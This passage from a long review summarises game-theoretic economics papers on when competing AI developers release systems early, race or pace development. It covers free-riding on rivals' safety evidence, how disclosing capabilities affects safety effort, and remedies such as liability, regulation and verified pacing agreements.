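The paper calls this the fear of missing out. A now bears only half of the first period's loss, and by releasing, it avoids arriving second. The formula has no term for evidence because A can free-ride, learning everything it needs to know from B's release.

An owner of both companies would do a different sum. Its gain from an early release is

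(1 − p) − pL + pL(1 − β²).

Market share has dropped out, because whatever A gains from it B loses. The value of the evidence is twice as large as in A's calculation, because it benefits both companies. If B waits, A is therefore more eager to release than their joint interest justifies when

(1 − p)(k − ½) > ½pL(1 − β²).

The left side is what A expects to take from B by going first, and the right side is what A's evidence is worth to B. If the right side is larger, A is too reluctant to go first.

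### Waiting, racing and a case that could go either way

Each formula gives a threshold for p, below which an early release is worthwhile. The table shows the thresholds for two levels of test quality, with L equal to 1 in the last two columns.

| An early release pays | if p is below | Test catches 75% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| for the two companies jointly | 1 / (1 + β²L) | 64.0% | 52.6% |
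| for A, if B waits | (k + ½) / [k + ½ + ½(1 + β²)L] | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| for A, if B releases | 2k / (2k + L) | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The joint threshold is the highest of the three with the weaker test, so developers can wait too long, and the lowest with the stronger test, so they can race. Three cases illustrate this, with profits in millions of dollars.

| Test catches | Risk | Neither releases | Only A releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
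|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62% | 5.4 each | A 2.6, B 11.4 | 7.0 each | Neither |
| 95% | 54% | 20.4 each | A 24.2, B 13.8 | 19.0 each | Both |
| 95% | 57% | 18.7 each | A 16.1, B 12.9 | 14.5 each | Both or neither |

At a risk of 62%, an early release by either company or both would raise joint profit from $10.9 million to $14 million. But if only A released, it would earn $2.8 million less than if both waited, while B would earn $6 million more. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which waiting is the equivalent of defecting, and the companies are too cautious when judged by joint profit.

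At 54% with the better test, the dilemma is reversed. Each company does better by releasing, whether or not the other releases, so both release and each earns $19 million instead of the $20.4 million it would have earned if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom with respect to joint profit.

At 57%, A would wait if it were sure that B would wait, and release if it were sure that B would release. Both would earn more if both waited, but A should release if it thinks the chance that B will release is above about 62%. The paper calls the outcome where both release a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

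With the weaker test, exactly one company also releases in a narrow band between 58.3% and 60.6%. The pair loses nothing by this, because a second release of an identical system would add no information. But the companies still have to settle who goes first. At 60%, the one that releases earns $8 million and the one that waits earns $12 million. Choi and colleagues consider only equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice. If the companies instead randomized, in equilibrium each would release 36% of the time, and 41% of the time neither would.

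### Why better tests can start a race

When the systems are perfectly correlated and the two periods count equally, the three thresholds in the table coincide at one quality of test,

β = 1/√(2k).

The only possible distortion is too little early release if the test is worse than this threshold, and a race if it is better. The formula doesn't include the cost of a failure.

| Market share kept by the first company | Test quality above which a race is possible |
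|---:|---:|
| 55% | 95% |
| 60% | 91% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 75% |

Better tests make waiting more attractive to the companies as a group, because the tests reveal more of what they would otherwise learn from an early release. But better tests don't reduce the market share a company can gain by going first, so a company may keep releasing early even when doing so no longer benefits the group.

The International AI Safety Report's doubts about tests before deployment may mean that β is well below 85% for the most serious dangers. If so, companies with a 70% first-mover share should tend to wait for each other over those dangers, and races should appear over the faults that tests catch well. But this prediction judges releases by the companies' joint profit, so the public could still be better off with fewer releases even when the companies would profit from more.

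In the same model, the effect of improving a test depends on the risk and on how good the test already is. At a risk of 57%, both companies release early when the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, and this is in their joint interest. When the test catches 89%, both still release, although waiting would be in their joint interest. At 95%, waiting becomes an equilibrium again, but a race is still possible. At a risk of 62%, one company releases when the test catches 65% of unsafe systems, which is enough. When the test catches 75%, neither releases, although it would be in their joint interest for at least one to do so. At 85%, neither releases, which is in their joint interest.

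### When the systems are only partly alike

Choi and colleagues then allow any correlation between 0 and 1, keeping the cost of a failure equal to one period's profit. When there are two equilibria, they assume the companies reach the one that is better for both. They find the main distortion changes as the systems become riskier.

| First mover's share | Race to the bottom | Insufficient early release | No distortion |
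|---:|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% to 54.5% | 54.5% to 73.2% | above 73.2% |
| 70% | 50% to 58.3% | 58.3% to 73.2% | above 73.2% |
| 90% | 50% to 64.3% | 64.3% to 73.2% | above 73.2% |

The boundary between the first two ranges is 2k/(2k + 1), so a larger first-mover advantage extends the range in which companies race, but never beyond 66.7%. Above 73.2%, the systems are so risky that no company releases early, whether the companies compete or cooperate. These ranges show where each distortion can occur, but whether it does at a given risk depends on the quality of the tests and the correlation.

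Greater correlation makes a race more likely within the first range. Suppose the risk is 57%, the first mover gets a 70% share, and the test catches 89% of unsafe systems. The companies would then do best jointly by waiting, whatever the correlation. Both waiting is an equilibrium if the correlation is below about 0.91, but above that the only equilibrium is for both to release. When A's system is safe and the correlation is high, B's is probably safe too, so A can expect to face B in the second period and the head start matters more. When the correlation is low, B may well have failed its test, which would leave A with the whole market whether or not it went first.

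In the second range, greater correlation generally makes the shortage of early releases worse. When the risk is 62% and the test catches 75%, joint profit is highest if both companies release. This can be an equilibrium if the correlation is below about 0.79. Above that, B's evidence is so useful to A that A would rather wait for it, and in the only equilibrium neither company releases. But if a higher correlation also makes waiting the better joint choice, there is no shortage.

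The fear of missing out can cause a race even between systems whose risks are unrelated. If A learns more from its own test than it would from B's result, A will follow its own test in the second period whatever happens to B, so it gains nothing from watching B. B's release only makes waiting less attractive, because A would enter the market second. Including such races, companies might race under a much wider range of conditions than the table implies.

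A company may also wait for reasons other than learning. If going first brings little advantage and the two systems' risks are unrelated, a company may wait because its rival's system will probably fail. The rival would then leave the market, and the company could have it to itself. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the rival's exit.

An extension of the model adds price competition, so two companies in the same market earn less in total than one would alone. When this loss is small, it makes a race more likely in conditions that already favour a race, because the joint gain from releasing early falls faster than each company's own gain from going first. In conditions that favour waiting, the effect can go either way.

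### How large the advantage is in AI

The results depend heavily on k, and nobody has measured it for AI. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think that it is well above half:

- Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. The Portuguese competition authority has stressed the value of unusual prompts, which a developer can't easily anticipate.
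- An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits, or that a company has built into its daily work, is costly to replace.
- A developer with a better model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one, as the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued.
- The cost of training a leading model is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

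The first two reasons depend on the release date, because a developer can't collect users' corrections or make itself hard to replace until it has users. The other two depend less on that date. A developer can use a powerful model internally without selling it, so the benefit of faster research comes mainly from developing the model first. High training costs favour companies with money, although an early release may help a company raise money.

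However, Choi and colleagues also cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user feedback gives less of an advantage when competitors can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. Technical leads can also be short. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model on important benchmarks in January 2025, at a fraction of the cost. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within two weeks of each other.

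A short technical lead gives customers more chances to leave the first product, but it doesn't show that k is small, because they may stay even after a rival has caught up. Qi expects lock-in to be stronger among businesses that build a developer's model into their own software than among people who use chatbots. If so, the pressure to go first differs between products, and a single value of k for the whole industry would be misleading.

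### Which assumptions produce the race

The model's results depend a good deal on the assumption that when both companies release unsafe systems, each bears only half the loss from a failure because each serves half the market. This is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice, but less so for a single break-in or scandal, which may hurt a small developer as much as a large one.

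The model's case for free-riding is more robust than its case for racing. If each company had to pay the full $100 million for its own failure, whatever its market share, the race would weaken. At a risk of 54% with the better test, only one company would release instead of two, although they would still be better off jointly if neither did. At 57%, the race driven by fear of missing out would disappear. Free-riding would persist at 62% with the weaker test, where neither company would release even though one release would still raise their joint profit.

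If unsafe systems didn't always fail immediately, a period without a failure at B would be weaker evidence of safety, and A would have less reason to wait for it. The company that went first might also keep its larger market share through the second period with an unsafe system.

In this model, a failure at one company does not harm the other. It can even help if the other company's system is safe and now has the market to itself. The model leaves out shared harm, which can weaken the incentive to wait.

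The two companies are also identical, and small differences between them could change the outcome. Suppose B expects to pay only half the cost of any failure, perhaps because it thinks it can avoid the lawsuits. At a risk of 57% with the better test, B now releases whatever A does. A then does better by releasing too, so a case that could have gone either way becomes a race. But at 62% with the weaker test, the same recklessness ends the deadlock, because B releases while A waits and learns, and their joint profit rises.

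Polborn (2025) finds a more general version of the first effect in a different model of competition for a prize. In that model, only the most reckless player determines whether a level of activity is an equilibrium, and all players choose the same level even if they value the prize differently. If AI companies behave the same way, one careful developer is little reassurance about the others. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real companies differ in their approach to safety and give Anthropic as an example, but they also cite a former Anthropic researcher who described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

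A company in the model can find out whether its system is safe but can't make it safer, so waiting is worth less than it would be if researchers could use the time to fix problems. Choi and colleagues call investment in safety an important direction for future research.

### Races without free evidence

In two other papers from 2026, time or money can improve safety, but developers have no temptation to wait for a rival's results. The papers show how much more one-sided the problem becomes without that temptation.

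In Qi's model, an AI system gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it. The first of two companies to release takes a fixed share of the market, which is 70% in the paper's numerical example. A company with no rival would release after 2.4 units of time, when its system had reached 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 units, at 32%. The best release time for society, counting the harm from poor systems, is 2.64 units.

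A company goes as early as time 0.38 because it expects its rival to go a moment later if it doesn't. At that time, leading with a bad product and following with a good one give the same payoff, so competition to be first eliminates the advantage of being first. Companies in this model have no reason to learn from a rival, since everyone already knows how quality and safety will improve.

The preprint is marked as preliminary and hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its conclusions don't follow from its own formulas. Qi predicts that both companies will release at the same early moment, and treats the cluster of releases in November 2025 as striking confirmation. In the model, a company that released early alongside its rival would get half the market for a poor product, which is worth about 0.15 in the model's units. It could get 0.21 by waiting until time 2.4 to release. The formulas therefore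 imply one early release and one late one.

Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire, because companies that had to stop improving their systems when they announced them would announce earlier and release worse systems. In the formulas, however, the waiting period reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so the companies would announce at the same time as before and the same system would reach the public later.

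Qi's preferred remedy is a minimum quality standard, which can bring the release date to the social optimum. This result depends on the assumption that better systems do less harm. That may be true of harm from errors and unreliable answers, but a more capable system can also be more dangerous, and the standard would then have to measure safety separately.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the work. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

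When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part. Tan's "suicide region" arises for a similar reason. Whether extra resources help also depends on this critical level. More resources for each company always speed up development. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, they can also make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, because companies can then also spend more on safety.

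This conflicts with Polborn's earlier paper, in which adding competitors makes the players less reckless once there are at least two. It also differs from models of pure experimentation, in which having more developers leads to more waiting. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on what the companies are competing over, and a two-company model like that of Choi and colleagues can't show what that effect is.

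The papers also differ on the value of one company's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too. In the duopoly of Choi and colleagues, B likewise waits if it is sure that A will, when the risk is 57% and the companies have the better test. But at a risk of 60% with the weaker test, B releases if A commits to waiting, because otherwise neither company would produce the evidence.

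### What could be done about it

Choi and colleagues focus their advice on cases where a failure would greatly harm the public and the two periods count about equally, so that early release is bad for society. They would first use liability to align the companies' joint interest with society's, and then remove the race that remains.

Reducing the advantage of going first can weaken the race. If the first company to release kept 55% of the market instead of 70%, neither company would release at a risk of 54% with the better test, and the race would end. But the same change can make the companies too cautious. At a risk of 60% with the weaker test, one company releases if the first to release keeps 70% of the market, but neither does if the share is 55%, and their expected joint profit falls from $20 million to $13.8 million.

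The paper's suggested method is public support for open-source and open-weight AI, which gives customers cheaper alternatives to the leading products. However, the model assumes that a developer can withdraw a system after a failure, and nobody can withdraw published weights. If many products adapted the same open model, the policy could also make their risks more alike, which Choi and colleagues want to avoid. Qi adds that the prospect of an open rival may lead the front-runner to release sooner, to earn what it can before prices fall.

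More diverse technology looks better in the model because it weakens both the race and the free-riding. Choi and colleagues propose giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data so that they can explore other approaches. If each system has a 62% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is safe rises from 38% when the systems are identical to 62% when they are unrelated. If both companies release, the same change raises their expected joint profit from $14 million to $37.6 million.

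Diversity also raises the chance that at least one of the two systems is unsafe, from 62% to 86%. This doesn't increase the average damage in the model, because a failure by one company does half as much harm as a failure by both. But if a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, diversity would make early release by both companies considerably more dangerous.

Because governments have little control over market advantages or technical similarity, Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation may be justified, and they cite the European Union's AI Act as an example. How strict the regulation needs to be depends on the kind of race. At a risk of 57% with the better test, each company is willing to wait if the other does, so a public promise that both believe might be enough. At 54%, each would gain by breaking such a promise, and only an enforceable rule would keep both from releasing.

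Companies that agree to delay their products may also face problems under competition law, since the joint-profit benchmark describes what a cartel would do. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, has called for antitrust guidance on when AI companies can coordinate and share information for safety. The model supports allowing agreements that stop a race, but it also gives regulators reason to check the terms, because when tests are weak and liability is low, companies maximize their joint profit by agreeing to release early.

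## What rivals can see of each other's capabilities and pace

An agreement to hold back works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it, which a rival's safety record doesn't show. That record helps a company judge whether its own system is dangerous, but to decide whether to slow down, the company also needs to know how capable its rivals' best systems are and how fast they are improving. Sharing the two kinds of information can have different effects. If company A has a clean record, company B can be more confident in its own similar system. If B learns that A is far ahead, it may stop trying to catch up, but if A is only just ahead, B may cut back on safety to overtake it.

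### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down to let safety work catch up. The heads of several American AI companies endorsed the idea of such a slowdown that month. The two firms in the model know exactly how dangerous the technology is, so neither gets safety evidence from the other's deployments or has a reason to wait for any.

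Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Only the capability of the more advanced firm, the leader, affects the risk. There is no danger while it stays at or below the level that safety work can support. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time, and its rate (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

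Under the racing strategy, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race until they reach the safety level and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety work catches up. A firm that is behind races to close the gap, and the leader decides how soon to slow down so that the other firm can catch up.

As an illustration, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of α = 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β = 10% a year. Safety work moves at half speed, the discount rate is 15%, and the hazard is constant above the safety level. A firm that slows to the pace of safety work while its rival races on gives up

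(1 − g)α = 10 percentage points of profit growth a year.

If both firms slow down, each gives up only

(1 − g)(α − β) = 5 percentage points a year,

because it also suffers less from its rival's progress. These two figures mark the boundaries between three regions. The table gives the value of each firm, measured in years of its current profit.

| Hazard above the safety level | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies |
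|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3% a year | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 8% a year | 10.0 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% a year | 10.0 | 5.0 | Pacing only |

At 3%, both firms do better by racing, so neither could rely on the other to pace. Racing isn't reckless judged by the firms' joint profit, but the model leaves out harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore some of society's losses.

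At 8%, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If A slows down while tied with B, B sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. A firm with a lead can remove the danger only until its rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paced until its rival drew level and then resumed racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Two firms that are already racing may therefore keep racing, although they are too reckless by the joint-profit benchmark.

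At 15%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety work favours pacing because firms have less growth to give up. If safety work moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At a hazard of 4.5%, the only equilibrium would then be pacing instead of racing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work is almost as fast as development if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance from the safety level, because racing firms then move into danger only slowly.

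Patience matters when the hazard grows, because the danger is greatest later. Fudenberg and Koh convert a growing hazard into an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would be just as valuable. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for every year of racing, the effective hazard in the example is 6.4%, so both strategies are equilibria. If the firms discounted the future at 30% a year instead of 15%, the effective hazard would be 3.7%, and they would race.

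Firms can also race until it is too late to pause. With a constant hazard of 8%, tied firms that are above the safety level will wait if safety work needs no more than about 2.3 years to catch up. If it needs longer, the danger during the wait and the lost growth outweigh the benefit of pacing, so the firms keep racing.

Between the two boundaries, firms can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The arrangement is fragile in practice, because a firm that wrongly believed its rival had sped up would start the race the threat was meant to prevent. The firms also have to agree on how much capability current safety work can support. If A thinks the limit is higher than B does, A can believe it is pacing while B believes A has started to race.

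Safety evidence could change which strategies are possible, although the model doesn't include learning. If good results persuaded both firms that the hazard was 4% rather than 8%, they would race, whereas at 8% they could pace. If an accident persuaded them that it was 15%, they would have a reason to slow down. The effect of sharing safety evidence on pace therefore depends on what the evidence shows.

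### Capabilities that stay inside the company

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. Real developers see each other's released systems but know much less about those still in the laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that rivals see a new system only after a fixed lag, when its developer deploys it.

A firm can race in secret during the lag before its rival notices. If the lag is six months and pacing for safety halves a firm's speed, a firm that stops pacing will gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before it is noticed. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up, because neither firm can exceed full speed. Pacing survives only if the prospect of a later race deters firms more than the head start attracts them.

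The longest lag that still allows pacing depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. The table compares the original example with one in which a firm's profit rises at 100% a year from its own progress and falls at 90% a year from its rival's. In both examples the firms gain 10% when they advance together, so the value of pacing together is the same in each, as is the value of racing together, and only the reward for getting ahead differs.

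| Hazard above the safety level | Longest lag with mild rivalry (20% and 10%) | Longest lag with fierce rivalry (100% and 90%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% a year | Pacing impossible | Pacing impossible |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years | 2.6 months |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years | 7 months |
| 12% a year | Any lag | 15 months |

When rivalry is fierce, a gap of a few months between internal and public capabilities can therefore be enough to prevent pacing. The gap makes no difference when the hazard is so low that the firms wouldn't pace anyway. The years and months aren't estimates for AI, because nobody has measured these growth rates or the hazard.

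In this version of the model, a system creates neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. That probably understates the problem, because internal systems can cause harm before rivals have seen them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A developer can also use a strong internal system to speed up its own research, which would make a hidden lead grow faster than it does in the model.

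The gap between internal and public capabilities also makes delayed releases harder to interpret. When a company postpones a product but keeps developing it, outsiders may think it has slowed down even though the gap is growing. Delaying deployment out of caution can therefore make the company's pace of development harder to verify.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Firms have to commit before they are tempted to race, because a firm that already has a secret lead has less reason to let anyone report it.

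### Seeing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that decide when to stop development for good. Development itself creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. They keep the profits from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where going further would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. When detection is slow, a firm that stops first may lose ground and face the same danger for a long time before its rival responds. If it is slow enough, both firms can race until a disaster happens, even though each would have stopped if the other had.

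But faster detection doesn't help at every level of trust. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. The firms can agree to stop together on a set date, but each is tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes this cheating more tempting, because the confirmation arrives sooner. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will respond sooner.

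In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with rates expressed per year, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, both firms race in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm does better by stopping first, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which both firms are certain to race forever. Two reasonable firms may still race forever in this case, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of this approaches zero as firms become more confident that their rivals are reasonable.

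Restraint can survive such low trust in this model only because the danger is extreme, with disasters striking racing firms once a year on average. The exact figures are therefore less useful than the finding that slightly better monitoring can make things worse, even though much better monitoring improves them. Firms in the model can also never restart after stopping, whereas AI companies can resume work after a pause. A firm would be less tempted to wait for confirmation if it could stop and then resume as soon as it found that its rival hadn't stopped.

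### When failures are public but deployments are not

Companies can also hide how much they are deploying, and a record without failures is weak evidence of safety unless others know how much use it covers. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, Bonatti and Hörner (2016) study the same kind of learning from breakdowns as Keller and Rady, but assume that players see one another's failures and not their choices.

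The result changes considerably when developers can't see each other's choices. In Keller and Rady's symmetric equilibrium, each developer deploys partially and expands as the risk falls. In Bonatti and Hörner's, each developer chooses a date at random, doesn't deploy at all until then, and deploys fully afterwards. With two developers, this is the only equilibrium.

The dates have to be unpredictable because of free-riding. If B knew when A would start, it would either start immediately, since it could learn nothing from A until then, or wait long enough to benefit from A's experience. Either way, the two wouldn't choose the same date. Partial deployment doesn't work either. An undecided developer could secretly deploy a little more, and if nothing failed, it would become more optimistic and want to deploy fully.

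The developers then come to disagree, although they have seen the same public record. Suppose A and B both start with a 25% estimate that their systems are unsafe, and an unsafe system fails once every five years on average. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other deployed in secret at the start of the year. In fact, only A did. A year passes without a failure.

| | Estimate if deployments are hidden | Estimate if deployments are visible |
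|---|---:|---:|
| A, which deployed | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| B, which waited | 23.3% | 21.4% |

A is more optimistic than the evidence warrants because it thinks B's system may also have run for a year without failing. B is too pessimistic because it thinks there may have been no failures only because nobody was deploying. In Bonatti and Hörner's equilibrium, the chance that a rival has started changes over time, but beliefs diverge for the same reason.

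Players are better off when they can see one another's choices. A developer that deploys openly without a failure encourages its rivals to follow, and this encouragement effect reduces the shortage of experimentation that free-riding causes. The scattered starting dates cause a separate loss, which a mediator could reduce by privately advising each player when to begin.

This case for openness applies when the informative event is a failure. When it is a success, seeing others' experiments yield nothing discourages players, and Bonatti and Hörner report that hiding choices can then be better. They also measure welfare by the players' own costs and leave out effects on the public. If a failure could greatly harm outsiders, the extra deployment that openness encourages might be too reckless by the social benchmark.

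Public releases are easy to see, so the model applies best to internal use, small trials and safety tests. It also suggests that a useful disclosure would cover how widely a product is used as well as its outcomes. Bonatti and Hörner point to the US Food and Drug Administration's identification system for medical devices, which provides information about both. An AI developer would report how many test runs or users a clean record covers. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it reported how many test runs it had searched for break-ins. A developer that reports only that it has found no incidents leaves its rivals in B's position.

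### Knowing who is ahead

Information about capability affects a different decision, which is how much safety to give up for speed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues introduced at the start. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a disaster harms both equally. As before, a state's performance is its capability, x, minus its level of safety, s. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding disaster, and e measures how much a state minds its rival's success.

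In the original model, the state with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A state whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a 56% chance of winning. At m = 6 it gives 82%, and at m = 20 more than 99%.

In a fully decisive race, the slightest lead is enough to win. If each state in such a race knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by e, again up to 1. With e at 0.9, two pairs of rivals would behave as follows.

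| Capabilities of leader and laggard | Chance of disaster if capabilities are private | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

Disclosure makes the leader more cautious when its rival is far behind, because the leader can be completely safe and still win. When the rival is close, disclosure makes the leader less cautious, because each state can see that giving up a little safety could decide the race. A leader that can't see its rival's capabilities behaves the same way whether the rival is close or far behind.

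Whether disclosure is good on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and how decisive a small lead is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above 6, and safer when it is below. When luck plays a bigger part, close rivals have much less to gain from cutting corners and quickly become safer. States that can't see their rivals' capabilities adjust more slowly, because a weak one never learns that it has little chance.

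Whether public information makes disaster more or less likely also depends on the spread of capabilities. In a fully decisive race with capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 65% with private information and 63% with public information. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the figures are 30% and 38%. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from races between two weak states, which a wider spread makes rare. It has less effect on the number of close races, which are the danger when capabilities are public.

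These figures apply when only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. That assumption suits a single breakthrough better than AI, where several developers run powerful systems at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's safety affects the risk. Suppose neither state knows even its own capability, the race is fully decisive and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. The chance of disaster is 20% if only the winner's safety matters and 56% if both states' safety matters equally. When both matter, each state relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

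### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If the United States had believed it was hopelessly behind, it might have given up. Instead it built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In October 1957 the Soviet Union demonstrated its capability by launching the first Sputnik satellite. The United States then prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

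The missile race suggests that unverifiable boasts may provoke a rival instead of discouraging it, and Sputnik suggests that public proof of a narrow lead can also provoke one. But these cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The paper has only one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and it can't separate the effect of information from the general hostility between the two countries.

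It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers understand how their resources translate into progress. Successive AI models fit that description fairly well. But leading companies in commercial AI have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests a small lead doesn't settle the contest. A race to a system that could rapidly improve itself might be much more decisive than a race for next year's customers, so disclosure could be harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

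Rivals already know a good deal about each other from released models, so confirming that the leading American companies are closely matched would tell them little new. Revealing that one of them had a much stronger or weaker internal model could change their behaviour considerably.

Companies may be able to coordinate their pace without fully revealing their capabilities to each other. An evaluator could confirm that a company had stayed within an agreed limit without publishing how capable its best system was or who was ahead. The other companies would then learn what they need to keep pacing, and less of what might tempt them to cut corners. This would work less well if a company's position relative to the limit also revealed its rank.

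### When a laggard gambles

A competitor that learns it is behind doesn't always show restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that can each see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait and learn how to use it more safely. Deploying a more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

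A laggard may decide that waiting means losing, so a dangerous version is its only chance. Suppose, to simplify, that it will certainly lose if it waits. Losing costs it e and a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is better when

e > d / (w + d).

If the laggard has a 30% chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 20%, it gambles when e, its hostility to the leader, is above 0.4. If it is less capable and its chance of winning is 10%, e must be above 0.67. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and still has a reasonable chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who has fallen behind but could still win by taking a shortcut.

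When the rivals are hostile and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles, so the danger falls if it catches up and no longer needs to. When the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is weak, it holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that close races are more dangerous when capabilities are public, but the states in their model choose only once and can't wait for a safer version. Disclosing a gap therefore reduces the danger only if the side that is behind can accept losing or has too little chance of winning to take the risk.

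Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example with fairly low hostility, both sides always deploy their most powerful version when its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above about 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both sides to deploy. Large enough improvements do reduce the overall danger, because the lower risk per attempt outweighs the extra deployment.

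The effects of sharing therefore depend on what rivals learn and on what they were about to do:

| What developers share | Behaviour it changes | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about whether systems are safe | Deployment | A clean record brings rivals in sooner, but the prospect of free evidence makes them wait for it |
| How much they are deploying, when failures are already public | Deployment | More and earlier deployment, and higher joint profit (Bonatti and Hörner) |
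| Internal capabilities and speed | Pace of development | Slower development at intermediate hazards, no help when the hazard is too low for pacing (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Whether they have stopped | Willingness to stop | Faster news helps when trust is high, but at intermediate trust it can first make stopping harder (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Capability levels that prove far apart | Safety effort | More safety (Emery-Xu and colleagues), unless a capable and hostile laggard gambles (Stafford and colleagues) |
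| Capability levels that prove close | Safety effort | Less safety, above all when a small lead is decisive (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |

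## Whether the benefits lost by waiting make competition too cautious

Joint profit leaves out the people who use AI and the people it could harm. Once we count users, waiting looks more expensive, and there is a simple argument that competing developers are too cautious:

- A developer that releases a safe system collects only part of its value, because users gain more from it than they pay.
- The release also gives rivals free evidence about their own systems.
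- The developer therefore ignores much of the good its release does, and holds back systems that society would want it to release.

Both premises are plausible, but they don't show that competition makes developers too cautious, because a developer also ignores any harm it doesn't have to pay for. A developer that ignores 90% of the benefit and 99% of the harm will be too reckless by the social benchmark.

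### The ratio test

Choi and colleagues turn this comparison into an exact test for a developer without rivals. Everything is in units of one period's profit. A safe system earns the developer 1 and gives users a further gain of C. An unsafe one costs the developer L in liability and costs society D in total, including the developer's share. With one period and no testing, the developer releases if

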